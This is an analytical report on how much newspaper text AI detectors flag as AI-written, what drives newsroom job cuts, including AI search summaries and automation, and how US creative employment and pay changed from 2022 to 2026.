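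Opinion articles and economics papers are very different from local news, though, and the error rate may be higher for other kinds of text. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used an open version of Pangram, which flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Older software may have written some of those pages, but a false positive rate of 1% is plausible.

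Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, the share of newspaper articles containing AI text would fall only from 9.1% to about 8.2%. But at the largest newspapers, where Pangram flagged only 1.7% of articles, the same error rate could mean that more than half of those were flagged by mistake.

Detectors also miss some AI text, which would make the true share higher than the measured share. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, for example, a detector missed text from fine-tuned models.

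Russell and colleagues also ran a second commercial detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human-written. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles, compared with about half expected by chance. GPTZero's result matched Pangram's label for 490 of the 500 articles labelled human-written, but for only 392 of the 500 labelled AI-generated.

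That makes a single AI label look less certain than Pangram's error rate suggests, but it doesn't show that Pangram overcounted AI articles overall. If the same proportions held across the whole sample, GPTZero would flag about 11,000 of the articles outside the mixed group, compared with Pangram's 9,800. Its total would be higher because Pangram labelled far more articles human than AI, so the 2% of human-labelled articles that GPTZero labelled AI would outnumber the AI-labelled articles that it labelled human.

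The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* states that four of its eight authors worked for Pangram. The company benefits if its detector seems accurate and if AI text seems common. But the paper's headline figure does not depend only on Pangram's claims, because the pre-ChatGPT articles and the second detector both support a share of roughly that size.

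### Where AI text appears

| Articles | Share that Pangram flagged |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |

The contrast between large and small newspapers is real but easy to exaggerate. Circulation figures were available for only about half the articles and counted printed copies, mostly in 2019. Among the 750 smaller newspapers with known circulation, the average share of flagged articles was 8.5%, but half of them had less than 3%, because a minority of small newspapers use a lot of AI and many use little or none.

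Ownership explains part of this. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at newspapers owned by two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but less than 1% at newspapers owned by Hearst and Nash Holdings. At Boone's newspapers, it flagged articles on many subjects, including 68% of those on science and technology and 56% of those on lifestyle and leisure. At CherryRoad's, AI use was most common in sport, where Pangram flagged 38% of articles. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, used AI mainly for weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of them.

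Weather had the highest AI scores of any topic, which is unsurprising for short reports based on figures. But weather reports made up only 0.76% of the sample. Even if AI had written every one, they would account for 8% of the flagged articles, so the 9% includes more than new versions of the old template stories.

About four fifths of the articles in other languages were in Spanish. Newspapers that serve Spanish speakers may be using AI to translate, and the researchers tested whether translation alone could cause errors in Pangram's results. They had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation more often made Pangram miss AI text than flag human text. Of the 100 articles that Pangram had classed as human-written in English, it flagged four as AI after translation into Spanish and 28 after translation into Japanese. Machine translation of human reporting could therefore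 explain only a small part of the high share of Spanish articles flagged as AI, at least if newspapers' translation software behaves like the model in the test.

### AI text from outside the newsroom

Newspapers can publish AI text without using AI themselves. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports for Pangram that 48% of the June 2026 releases on PR Newswire, the largest distributor of press releases in the US, contained AI text, roughly double the rate a year earlier. If a small newspaper prints a release unedited, Pangram may flag the article as AI text even though it was the company that sent the release that used AI.

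Sources also use AI to write their statements. Russell and colleagues tested longer quotations separately, and Pangram classed at least one as AI-written in 3.4% of the human-written articles they could check. In one such article, about a grant for shade and greenery at schools, the reporter apparently wrote the story but received the quotation as a prepared statement.

Some newspapers may be using AI to reword stories that others have already published. Among articles with nearly identical content but different wording, Pangram classed 14.3% as AI-generated, compared with 3.1% of exact copies. A newspaper might once have given this rewording to a junior reporter, or not done it at all.

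### Opinion pages

At three leading US newspapers, AI text is more common in opinion articles than in news. Russell and colleagues collected 44,803 opinion articles that *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* published between August 2022 and September 2025. The share that Pangram flagged as containing AI text rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, it flagged 4.6% of opinion articles and 0.7% of other articles in the same papers, so opinion articles were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged. Pangram classified most of the flagged articles as a mix of human and AI text.

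Most of the articles written with AI came from guest contributors, particularly politicians, executives and scientists. For veteran columnists, the rate of AI use was below 0.5%. Few guests make a living from newspaper articles, so AI is probably not taking this work from journalists. It may be taking some from the aides and ghostwriters who draft articles for busy people.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran Pangram on 310 guest articles that the same three newspapers had published over about a month. Pangram classed 10 as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% in all. This share is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.6% for 2025, which also covered staff columnists.

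One of the ten shows that even a score of 100% reveals little about how an article was written. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, said he had written his article from his own ideas and then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, whose article in *The Wall Street Journal* also scored 100%, said he now writes everything with AI "for the same reason I use a calculator".

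The newspapers disagree about whether this is acceptable. *The New York Times* bans the use of AI to draft guest essays, and *The Washington Post* makes guest writers confirm they did not use it. Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s opinion pages, defended Druckenmiller's article and said that what matters is whether the argument is the author's own.

### Change over time

Russell and colleagues collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters, from before and after ChatGPT's release, to see how individual habits had changed. Nine of the reporters had at least ten years' experience. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles from before the release, but 15.7% of those from 2023, 36.1% from 2024 and 40.4% from 2025.

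The ten are not typical, because the researchers chose people with at least three flagged articles in the main sample. In 2025 the share of their articles that was flagged ranged from about 2% to 90%, with the highest share belonging to the most prolific of the ten. The exercise is mainly useful as a test of the detector. If Pangram were mistaking a reporter's natural style for AI, it would have flagged her older articles too.

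The national share may have changed since the summer of 2025. In June 2026 the researchers announced on their website, AI News Audit (2025), that they had added newer articles and rescored the whole collection with a later version of Pangram, but the announcement did not include a new overall percentage.

Figures for the wider web suggest that AI writing has kept spreading. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, and on more than a third of the sampled pages published since ChatGPT's release. The newspaper articles in the audit were also all published after that release, so newspapers seem to have used much less AI than other websites. Part of the gap may be because the web sample is more recent and was checked with a different version of the detector.

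### What newspapers tell readers

Newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. For a revised version of their paper, Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven (3.5%) disclosed the use of AI. An earlier check of 100 articles had found five disclosures, which is still the count in the abstract of the conference version (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2026). Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under certain conditions and two prohibited it. None of the ten reporters disclosed using AI either.

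The sample took one article from each newspaper, so it provides little evidence about owners that publish labelled AI text in bulk. Advance, for example, discloses AI use in its weather reports. The share of all AI articles that carry a notice could therefore be higher than 3.5%.

The researchers then fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones, and therefore state that AI articles are 8.2 times as likely to contain such claims. In one article about a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations did not match the transcript. In another, about its own history, a newspaper claimed to print five days a week when it printed two.

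Because one group had only five errors, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 20. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the newspaper using it. A newspaper that publishes unedited AI drafts may have nobody to check its human-written articles either. People probably still produce most of the errors, because they still write most of the news. If the same rates held across the whole sample, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and 8,500 human-written ones would contain a false claim.

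### How comfortable readers are

Most readers say they don't want AI to write their news. The main source is the Digital News Report, an annual Reuters Institute survey that covered 48 markets in 2026. Russell and colleagues cite the 2025 edition, in which 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news produced by people and AI together. According to the broadcasting trade site IBC, an earlier edition found that 52% of Americans and 63% of Britons would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI. People minded less if journalists used AI for tasks such as transcription and translation.

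The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports a more favourable figure from the 2026 edition, in which 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. These users have chosen to get news from chatbots, which only 10% of respondents do every week. Their trust in a chatbot's answers is weak evidence of how a local newspaper's subscribers would feel about AI-written articles.

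Newspapers would have a commercial reason to keep human writers if readers acted on their stated preferences, but readers can do that only if they know which articles AI wrote. Publishers have little incentive to tell them, since 56% of Americans say they would have less confidence in an article if they learned that AI had written it, according to a Pew survey that Russell and colleagues cite. iMEdD Lab reports that the 2026 Digital News Report found disclosure "remains the exception" in Greece, where a journalists' union adopted an AI code of ethics in 2025.

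### Replacing reporters or filling gaps

AI writes 9% of articles, but it has not necessarily taken 9% of the jobs. Small newspapers usually have the fewest reporters, so AI text is probably most common where staff are fewest, though that pattern has more than one possible explanation.

Pangram would give two newspapers the same score if AI wrote the same share of their articles, even if AI had replaced a reporter at only one of them. Suppose the first newspaper has two reporters who each write ten articles a week, and its owner dismisses one and has AI write ten articles instead. The second lost one of its two reporters years ago, has published only ten articles a week since, and now adds ten written by AI. Both newspapers now publish 20 articles a week, and AI writes half of them.

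The audit covers a single summer and includes no staffing data, so it can't show whether AI is replacing reporters or filling gaps. Researchers would need staffing records from before and after each newspaper began using AI. Faster cuts to reporters at chains that use a lot of AI than at similar chains that use little would suggest replacement. If the heavy users kept their staff steady while publishing more articles, AI would more likely be filling gaps.

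The ten reporters used AI heavily and kept working, but this is weak evidence for the more hopeful reading. The researchers could choose only from reporters who were still publishing in 2025, so the group could not include anyone whom AI had already replaced.

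## Newsroom jobs and the causes of their decline

US newspapers were losing journalists long before chatbots could write articles. Newspaper newsrooms employed about 71,000 people in 2008 and about 31,000 in 2020, according to Pew Research Center's analysis of government employment data. Readers moved online, and advertisers followed them to sites such as Craigslist, Google and Facebook. Online-only news sites added roughly 10,000 newsroom jobs over the same period, about a quarter of what newspapers lost.

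That fall works out at almost 7% a year, so a newspaper that loses 7% of its journalists in 2026 may be doing no worse than newspapers did before generative models existed. The blog Media Confidential (2026) estimates that US newspaper employment recently fell by about 8%, or 6,900 jobs. That is only slightly faster, but the estimate implies a workforce of about 86,000, which must include many people who aren't journalists.

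### What the layoff counts show

Press Gazette tracks journalism job cuts in the UK and the US using company announcements and media reports. *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US* (Tobitt, 2026) reports 3,444 cuts in 2025, about two thirds of them in the US. The total was at least 3,875 in 2024 and about 6,000 in 2023, excluding some 2,000 Canadian jobs that Press Gazette also counted that year. Announced cuts fell for two years in a row while generative models improved quickly.

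Media Confidential's *Over 17,000 Media Jobs Slashed in 2025* (2025) reports that US news organisations cut 2,254 jobs in the first 11 months of 2025, down from 4,537 a year earlier. This 50% fall in job cuts is much larger than the 11% fall in Press Gazette's count. The two counts have similar US totals for 2025, so most of the difference comes from their figures for 2024.

Layoffs can fall even while newsrooms keep shrinking. A newsroom of 100 that cuts a fifth of its staff two years in a row loses 20 people and then 16, although the rate of cuts is the same. But in an industry shrinking by about 7% a year, this effect can explain only a small part of the drop in layoffs since 2023.

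Press Gazette's count covers mainly editorial jobs, with some from product and commercial teams. Tobitt thinks the true figure is probably much higher, because the count consists mostly of cuts announced by larger companies. It also leaves out unfilled vacancies and freelancers whose commissions stop, and it deducts new jobs inconsistently. The magazine publisher People Inc is listed with 369 cuts in 2025, although its chief executive said the company had hired 320 people over the previous year. Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and many regional newspapers, is listed with 186, the difference between the 321 jobs it planned to cut and the 135 it planned to create.

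*Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) gives no running total, and its latest entry is from 21 October. The entries with numbers add up to roughly 2,500 job cuts, excluding the BBC's plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs across the whole corporation, the 340 cuts at the broadcaster Channel 4 and the 315 casual journalists who may lose work at *The Guardian*. Including those three would roughly double the total, so whether 2026 turns out better or worse than 2025 will depend largely on what counts as a journalism job.

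The tracker also records the reasons that managers gave.

| Employer | Jobs in 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Scripps, local television | 268 in August | AI, automation and centralised roles |
| GB News, television | Up to 90 | Automated workflows |
| Future, technology websites | More than seven | Less traffic from search |
| *Minnesota Star Tribune* | 65 | Readers moving to social media, and lower advertising revenue |
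| McClatchy, local newspapers | More than 90 | Too little interest from subscribers |
| NPR, public radio | Up to 30 | Loss of federal subsidies and changing audience habits |
| Pink News | Up to 11 | Changes at Snapchat, its main source of revenue |

Journalists can lose their jobs because AI does their work or because it draws away their readers. Managers can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Testing each explanation requires different evidence. Only a few of the dozens of entries in the tracker mention AI or automation.

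### When software does the work

Most news organisations had not cut jobs because of AI by the start of 2026, according to a survey of 280 news leaders in 51 countries. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, ran the survey for its annual report on trends and predictions. In it, 67% of leaders said that AI had not led to any job cuts, 16% said they had cut staff slightly, and 9% said they had added roles or costs.

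Slight cuts at 16% of organisations would remove few jobs overall. If 100 newsrooms employed 50 people each, and 16 of them each cut two jobs because of AI, the group would lose 32 of its 5,000 jobs. That is less than 1%, compared with the 7% that newspapers used to lose every year without AI.

The survey has limits, however. Each leader counts once, so a small website that cut nobody affects the result as much as a national broadcaster that cut hundreds. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled because the remaining staff now work faster may not count that as a job saved. Leaders may also not want to admit that software replaced their staff. The survey also predates the two largest cuts that managers linked to automation in 2026, at Scripps and GB News.

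In August Adam Symson, chief executive of Scripps, which owns local television stations across the US, announced 268 job cuts and said the company was "leaning into AI, automation, technology and the centralisation of some roles". By then, the company had cut 432 jobs since January, along with 126 open positions, about 12% of its staff in total. The media newsletter Status reported that stations in about a dozen markets were switching to news programmes without anchors, in which AI helps with the transitions between recorded segments.

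An anchor's job includes introducing each report and leading into the next, so AI at Scripps seems to be taking over work that people were doing. But Symson also mentioned centralisation, which can eliminate jobs without AI. A month earlier, the New York broadcaster News 12 had reportedly replaced separate programmes for four areas with a single one, cutting at least 30 jobs, and its owner did not mention AI in its statement. Scripps has not published how many jobs each change eliminated.

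AI's role in the job cuts at Axios, a US news site, is harder to judge. When Axios cut 11 newsroom jobs in March, its publisher told staff that the company was starting to see how AI could automate some tasks, according to an April version of Tobitt's tracker. In August Axios eliminated its data visualisation team, which once had 13 designers and developers. Danielle Alberti, who managed the team and lost her job with it, wrote that she had sometimes joked about trying "to automate myself out of a job". Her remark suggests that software had taken over some of the team's work, but it doesn't show that Axios closed the team for that reason.

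### When AI search takes the readers

Google now answers many searches with an AI-written summary above the links. Someone who wants to know when a film comes out can read the answer without opening the article it came from. The news site then gets no visit and shows no advertisement. It earns less from the article even if the journalist wrote it without AI and does the job better than any model.

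The losses depend on how much a site relies on search. Suppose 40% of a site's visits come from Google search and all its revenue comes from advertising. If search visits fall by a third, the site loses about 13% of its visits and roughly the same share of its revenue. To cut its payroll by that proportion, a newsroom of 30 would have to lose four people. If 80% of the visits came from search, it would have to lose eight.

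Google sent 33% fewer search visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures that the Reuters Institute obtained from Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic. The news leaders the institute surveyed expected search traffic to fall by another 43% over three years.

It isn't clear how much of the fall AI caused. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on people's phones, fell by 21% over the same period. People don't type questions into Discover, so AI answers to searches can't directly explain that drop. If whatever reduced Discover traffic also reduced search traffic by 21%, AI answers and other changes specific to search would account for only about 12 of the 33 percentage points. This comparison is crude, because Google can change its recommendations without changing its search results. The starting date may also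 exaggerate the fall, since the US held a presidential election in November 2024 and people probably looked up more news than usual.

Few people were replacing news sites with chatbots. In a 2025 survey cited in Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs* (2026), 9% of US adults said they often or sometimes got news from chatbots, and 75% said they never did. If news sites were already losing many readers to AI, it was probably mostly through search.

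Several publishers have blamed job cuts on lost traffic. Future, which owns Tom's Guide and TechRadar, cited the decline in search traffic when it laid off staff in October 2026, and its site Android Central reportedly lost its whole editorial team. The British sports publisher GRV Media shrank from about 156 people to 94 in late 2025 after its monthly audience fell by around 65%. Its co-founder, Vic Daniels, complained about the power of platforms such as Google and Facebook to change their algorithms, which they were doing long before generative AI.

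A publisher can lose visitors without losing revenue. *Newsweek*'s traffic fell by about 75% in a year, but its chief executive expected revenue to pass $100 million for the first time, thanks to healthcare advertising, business rankings and video. The magazine still reportedly laid off people in its rankings, video, sales and product teams.

Falling traffic is one of several causes of job cuts at the free newspaper *Metro*. *Metro proposes to cut 60 jobs across print and online* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the company cut staff in November 2025 after traffic and advertising revenue fell, and that in October 2026 it proposed cutting 61 more jobs to get "back on a sustainable footing". But it had restructured in 2023 because of heavy losses after the pandemic, so it was in financial trouble before AI answers were common.

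Weaker search traffic also makes large amounts of routine copy less valuable, whether people or AI write it. USA Today Co, formerly Gannett, told staff in September 2026 that producing more content no longer increased its audience as much as it used to. Reach announced the same month that it would focus less on the number of stories and more on original journalism, while cutting 220 editorial jobs and creating 60. Generative models make short, routine stories cheaper to produce, but fewer people may see them.

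### When managers blame AI

Managers may have reasons to mention AI when they cut jobs, even if it had little to do with the decision. Reorganising around a new technology can make a company look ambitious to investors, while cutting jobs because it is short of money makes it look weak.

*The Telegraph* announced up to 100 job cuts in October 2026, almost four months after the German publisher Axel Springer took it over. Brooker (2026), in *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*, reports that management wanted to turn the newspaper into a "global, AI-powered" business. But in a memo, management also asked for faster decisions and a simpler organisation, which new owners often want, and said that three years of uncertainty over the sale had limited the newspaper's ability to invest. In the reported parts of the memo, management doesn't say that software will do the work of the people who leave.

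Employers across the US economy often name AI when they announce layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 28% of them, or about 21,000 jobs, to AI and a third to market and economic conditions (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*). These figures cover every industry and rely on employers' own explanations, so they don't measure how many jobs AI actually replaced, least of all in newsrooms.

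News companies also have a reason to keep quiet about AI, because many readers say they would trust AI-written articles less. Journalists may therefore suspect that AI is behind job cuts even when managers haven't mentioned it. When Reach cut about 50 sports jobs in the summer of 2025, it said it wanted to reduce duplication. Its branch of the National Union of Journalists (NUJ) asked what part AI played in the company's thinking, calling this "the elephant now in the room", according to BusinessCloud. The union said Reach would halve the number of reporters dedicated to Liverpool, Manchester United and the London clubs, and feared that its titles would share more articles. Publishers can share articles between titles without AI, so it isn't clear whether AI played a part in the cuts.

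A manager's statement is therefore weak evidence by itself, whether or not it mentions AI. It is more convincing if the company can name the tasks that software has taken over and if those tasks still get done after people leave.

### *The Washington Post*

On 4 February 2026 *The Washington Post* announced that it would cut a third of its staff, including more than 300 of about 800 journalists. It closed its sports and books departments, greatly reduced its foreign reporting, suspended its daily podcast and began restructuring its local news desk.

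The Washington Post's executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff that the company's structure was "too rooted in a different era", when the newspaper dominated its local print market. Pew Research Center reports that he also cited a steep fall in online traffic amid the rise of generative AI, among other factors. Many of the newspaper's employees and former leaders condemned the layoffs, and some criticised decisions by its owner, Jeff Bezos.

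The *Post* stopped doing much of its journalists' work, and there is little sign that software took it over. If AI had been writing the sports pages, the newspaper could have kept the section and dismissed the writers, much as Microsoft kept the MSN homepage in 2020 without the journalists who had selected its stories.

AI more plausibly contributed to the cuts by reducing the newspaper's readership, a loss Murray himself cited. But lost traffic alone can't explain a cut of this size, since other newspapers faced the same changes in search and did not dismiss more than a third of their journalists. Murray's remark about the print era also points to a problem that had been growing for decades. AI may have made the newspaper's finances worse, but nobody has published figures that separate its effect from those of the owner's decisions and the older decline.

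### The Associated Press

AP had said that nobody lost a job when it automated its earnings stories. On 6 April 2026 it offered journalists in the US buyouts (payments for agreeing to leave). The News Media Guild, their union, said more than 120 people had received an offer. About 40 accepted, and AP laid off another 20 in May.

Bauder and Lichtenberg (2026) give the fullest early account in *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists*. Both are close to the subject, as Bauder works for AP and Lichtenberg is the *Fortune* editor who writes with AI. They report that AP's revenue from newspapers had fallen by 25% in four years. Large newspaper companies once provided most of AP's income and now provide 10%. Gannett and McClatchy dropped AP in 2024, and another chain, Lee Enterprises, wanted to leave its contract early.

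AP's executive editor, Julie Pace, said that "the AP is not in trouble" and that it was moving from newspaper stories to video and other visual journalism. She said the agency would cut its global staff by less than 5%. AP offered the buyouts only to staff in the US, so the share of its American journalists who left was probably higher.

The union blamed management's choices. It said that AP refused to give its journalists suitable training and tools and continued "to get rid of experienced staff and flirt with artificial intelligence". It also said AP had ignored a request it made a week earlier to bargain over AI. AP had no immediate comment on that claim. After the May layoffs, the union's acting president, Kimberlee Kruesi, pointed out that AP had dismissed experienced photographers while claiming to put visual journalism first.

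Neither side said that software had taken over the departing journalists' work. AP's loss of newspaper customers explains the cuts better, and much of that loss resulted from the newspapers' own long decline. Later that year, AP moved some photo and video production to workers in India, not to software, eliminating up to 30 jobs.

AI has also brought AP money. Its revenue from technology companies grew by 200% in four years. Its customers include OpenAI, which licensed part of its archive in 2023, and Google, which uses AP news in its chatbot. These companies want reliable news, so AI raises demand for what AP produces. Journalists benefit only if AP spends the income on reporting, but in spring 2026 it was cutting its reporting staff in the US while this income grew.

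### GB News

GB News came closer than *The Washington Post* or AP to saying that automation had made people unnecessary. In July 2026 the British television channel proposed cutting up to 90 jobs, about a third of its workforce, in divisions including editorial, technology and human resources. It believed it could run with fewer people because it had automated some workflows. It had been broadcasting AI-generated sports bulletins since 2024.

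A GB News spokesman promised that programming would not change, but a former employee told *The Times* that newsrooms absorb cuts by producing "fewer stories, done less well", according to The New World's *GB News faces a swathe of job cuts*. If the channel produces the same amount of news with a third fewer people, that would be good evidence that software can do their work, but the former employee's account suggests it will simply do less. Nobody has yet published a comparison of its output before and after the cuts.

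GB News also had a strong financial reason to cut jobs. It lost £22 million in the year to May 2025 and has lost more than £131 million since its launch in 2021. Cutting all 90 jobs would save £4.5 million a year at £50,000 per job, a generous estimate given that producers start on £30,000. That is about a fifth of the annual loss. The channel might therefore have cut jobs without any new software, but automation may have determined which jobs it thought it could do without.

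### What unions can negotiate

A union can bargain over how its members' employer uses AI, but it can't stop Google from summarising the news. The terms most directly related to jobs require an employer to warn the union before introducing an AI tool, negotiate over its effects, or keep a person responsible for what the newsroom publishes.

The US politics site Politico has such a contract. The contract requires Politico to give its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect members' work, and to have people oversee AI used in journalism. In late 2025 an arbitrator, a private judge who settles contract disputes, ruled that Politico had broken these terms. The case concerned AI-written live summaries of political events in 2024 and a tool that generated reports for paying subscribers.

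The ruling shows that a union can enforce rules on AI, but it was about notice and oversight rather than dismissals. Politico cut 3% of its staff at the start of 2026. An employer that gives notice, negotiates and keeps an editor in charge may still be able to introduce the tool and later employ fewer people.

Rules on outsourcing may matter just as much. In November 2025, Hearst told staff at *The Dallas Morning News* that it planned to eliminate the copy desk and send page production elsewhere, which would cut 26 jobs, according to the newspaper's union. The union called this a "direct violation" of its contract. AI had no reported role in the plan, but a clause that bars outsourcing could also apply if the outside company used AI to do the work.

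Most journalists who are covered by rules on AI probably have only guidelines, which management can change. In a Reuters Institute survey of British journalists, 60% said their main employer had guidelines on at least one of the AI issues in the questionnaire. Only 44% reported guidelines on human oversight and control, and the survey didn't cover whether the guidelines protected jobs.

### Journalists who train AI models

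Some journalists who have lost work now earn money by improving AI models. Developers pay people to write sample questions and answers, compare a model's responses and correct its mistakes, work that suits writers well. In February 2025 Nieman Lab described journalists who worked through Outlier, a website owned by Scale AI, whose customers included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The journalists ranged from people starting their careers to those with more than ten years' experience. Several had turned to Outlier to add to their income or replace their work in journalism, because staff jobs were disappearing or freelance assignments were becoming scarce.

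For journalists who train AI models, AI has created paid work that uses their skills but is not reporting. The work may also be temporary, since each project aims to produce a model that needs less correction. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who had worked for Meta compared AI to a car and people to its fuel.

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many journalists do this work or what they earn from it.

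## Creative employment and pay in national statistics, 2022 to 2026

Newsrooms employ only a small part of the people who write, edit or draw for a living. National statistics also cover those who work elsewhere, such as copywriters at banks and designers at hospitals. Two analysts have used US statistics to look for AI's effect on creative workers, and they seem to disagree. One finds no clear fall in artists' pay, while the other counts more than 200,000 lost jobs.

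### Steady pay and lost jobs

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compared US artistic occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, using data from 2017 to 2024. Makridis ranked the occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' scores for exposure to language models. He gives some of these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article for the polling company Gallup.

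| Artistic occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors, disc jockeys | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

In figures collected from employers, pay for composers and animators, whose work is more exposed to AI, did not fall relative to pay for actors and dancers after 2022. Such a fall would be expected if AI had lowered pay. The estimated effect of exposure on earnings was slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In Census Bureau data, which include freelancers, the earnings of exposed artists rose modestly in 2023, but part of that gain was lost in 2024.

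In some versions of the analysis, Makridis found modestly slower job growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023, but other versions did not show this difference.

Hours changed more clearly than pay. Artists in occupations exposed to AI worked longer hours from 2022 onwards, and their hours were still higher in 2024. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can't explain an increase that had already begun in that year's data. Longer hours can reduce hourly pay even when annual pay stays the same. If a designer earns $50,000 a year and her hours rise from 2,000 to 2,100, her hourly pay falls from $25 to about $23.80.

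In *Post-ChatGPT*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at his own university, Makridis calls the findings "somewhat positive" and acknowledges that the margins of error were large. He also warns that the findings describe only the early days of generative AI.

Joseph Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, used more recent figures in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) and reached a much gloomier result. He found that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. Media employment had previously fallen this fast for this long only around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, but there was no general recession this time.

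Film and sound recording accounted for nearly half of the losses. The film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of its total. Its employment fell by about 9% a year, faster than newspaper newsroom employment fell between 2008 and 2020. Publishing lost more than 70,000 jobs. All the other creative industries, including broadcasting and graphic design, accounted for the remaining few tens of thousands of losses.

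### How both results can be right

Politano counted jobs by industry and Makridis by occupation. An industry count includes everyone who works for a film studio or publisher, even the accountants, while an occupation count includes everyone who does a particular kind of work, whoever employs them. If a film company closes and dismisses 100 people, ten of them artists, the industry loses 100 jobs but artistic occupations lose at most ten. If one of those artists then finds work as an animator at a software company, artistic occupations lose only nine.

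Publishing alone lost more jobs in four years than the country has journalists (49,300). Many of those jobs were almost certainly in other occupations, such as advertising sales and printing.

The two analyses also end at different times, which explains only part of the gap. Makridis's data stop in 2024, and Politano's article appeared in September 2026. At the steady rate of about 50,000 a year that Politano describes, roughly 80,000 of the losses came after Makridis's data end, and the other 120,000 or so came within his period.

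Self-employment also explains some of it. Monthly counts of jobs by industry normally come from employers' payrolls, so they leave out a magazine designer who loses her job and becomes a freelancer. The Census Bureau's survey still records her as a working designer, which is why Makridis prefers the Census data.

Steady average pay also doesn't rule out a shrinking occupation, because the average rises when low earners leave. Suppose five artists earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, an average of $40,000. If the two lowest earners leave for other work, the average for the remaining three is $50,000, even though nobody got a raise. However, Makridis's employment figures show no large fall up to 2024.

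Finally, Makridis's exposure scores may misclassify some occupations, because Eloundou and colleagues mostly gave image generation only half weight. If image generators cut pay in an occupation with a low score, pay in the less exposed group would fall, and comparing the groups would hide the loss. This matters more for illustrators than for writers, because the scores best measure the kind of work writers do.

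### Live entertainment as a comparison group

Politano suggests that the clearest evidence of AI's influence may be that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows at a healthy pace. This is an informal difference-in-differences comparison, with concerts and theatres as the unaffected group. It helps rule out the explanation that Americans simply cut their spending on entertainment, since venues would probably have lost jobs too.

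But the comparison can't separate the effects of AI from those of other causes that hurt digital media but not live events. Politano himself lists several, including mergers in Hollywood, audiences switching to creators on social media, and production moving abroad. Live shows for a local audience can't be moved abroad the way filming can.

The starting date, four years before Politano's article, is another problem. In autumn 2022, venues that had closed during the pandemic were probably still rehiring. Film and streaming companies had gained viewers while people stayed at home, so they may have been about to shrink anyway. The invented figures below show how this could distort the result.

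| Invented employment, autumn 2022 = 100 | Autumn 2026 | Part of the change due to the pandemic's end | Change left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital media | 85 | −5 | −10 |
| Live entertainment | 115 | +10 | +5 |

The simple comparison gives a gap of 30 points. Without the after-effects of the pandemic, the gap would be 15 points, and it would still reflect offshoring, mergers and social media as well as AI. A better test would use data starting well before 2020 and check whether the two groups used to move together.

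Live entertainment may also grow because digital work gets cheaper, as Politano describes happening in music. File sharing and then streaming drove down the price of recordings, until a month's access to almost all recorded music cost about as much as one album had in 2000. Musicians responded by earning more of their income from concerts. If AI has a similar effect, it adds jobs in live entertainment, the comparison group, so the gap between the two groups overstates the losses in digital media. Most writers and illustrators would benefit little from this shift, because they have less to sell in person than a band does.

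AI also poorly explains which digital media industries lost the most jobs. Film and sound recording lost the most, even though generative models could write advertising copy and draw illustrations well before they could produce usable film footage. AI better explains the losses in publishing, but Politano regards them partly as a continuation of losses that technology has caused for decades. The downturn in graphic design is more suggestive of an effect from AI, because employment there had been stable in earlier years.

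Makridis's analysis has a related weakness because his less exposed occupations include dancers, choreographers and actors. If performers were recovering from the pandemic in 2022 and 2023, more exposed artists would have looked worse by comparison even without AI. That weakens the evidence that AI slowed employment growth in 2023, but it makes the pay result a little more convincing, because exposed artists' earnings did not fall behind even though the comparison was probably biased against them.

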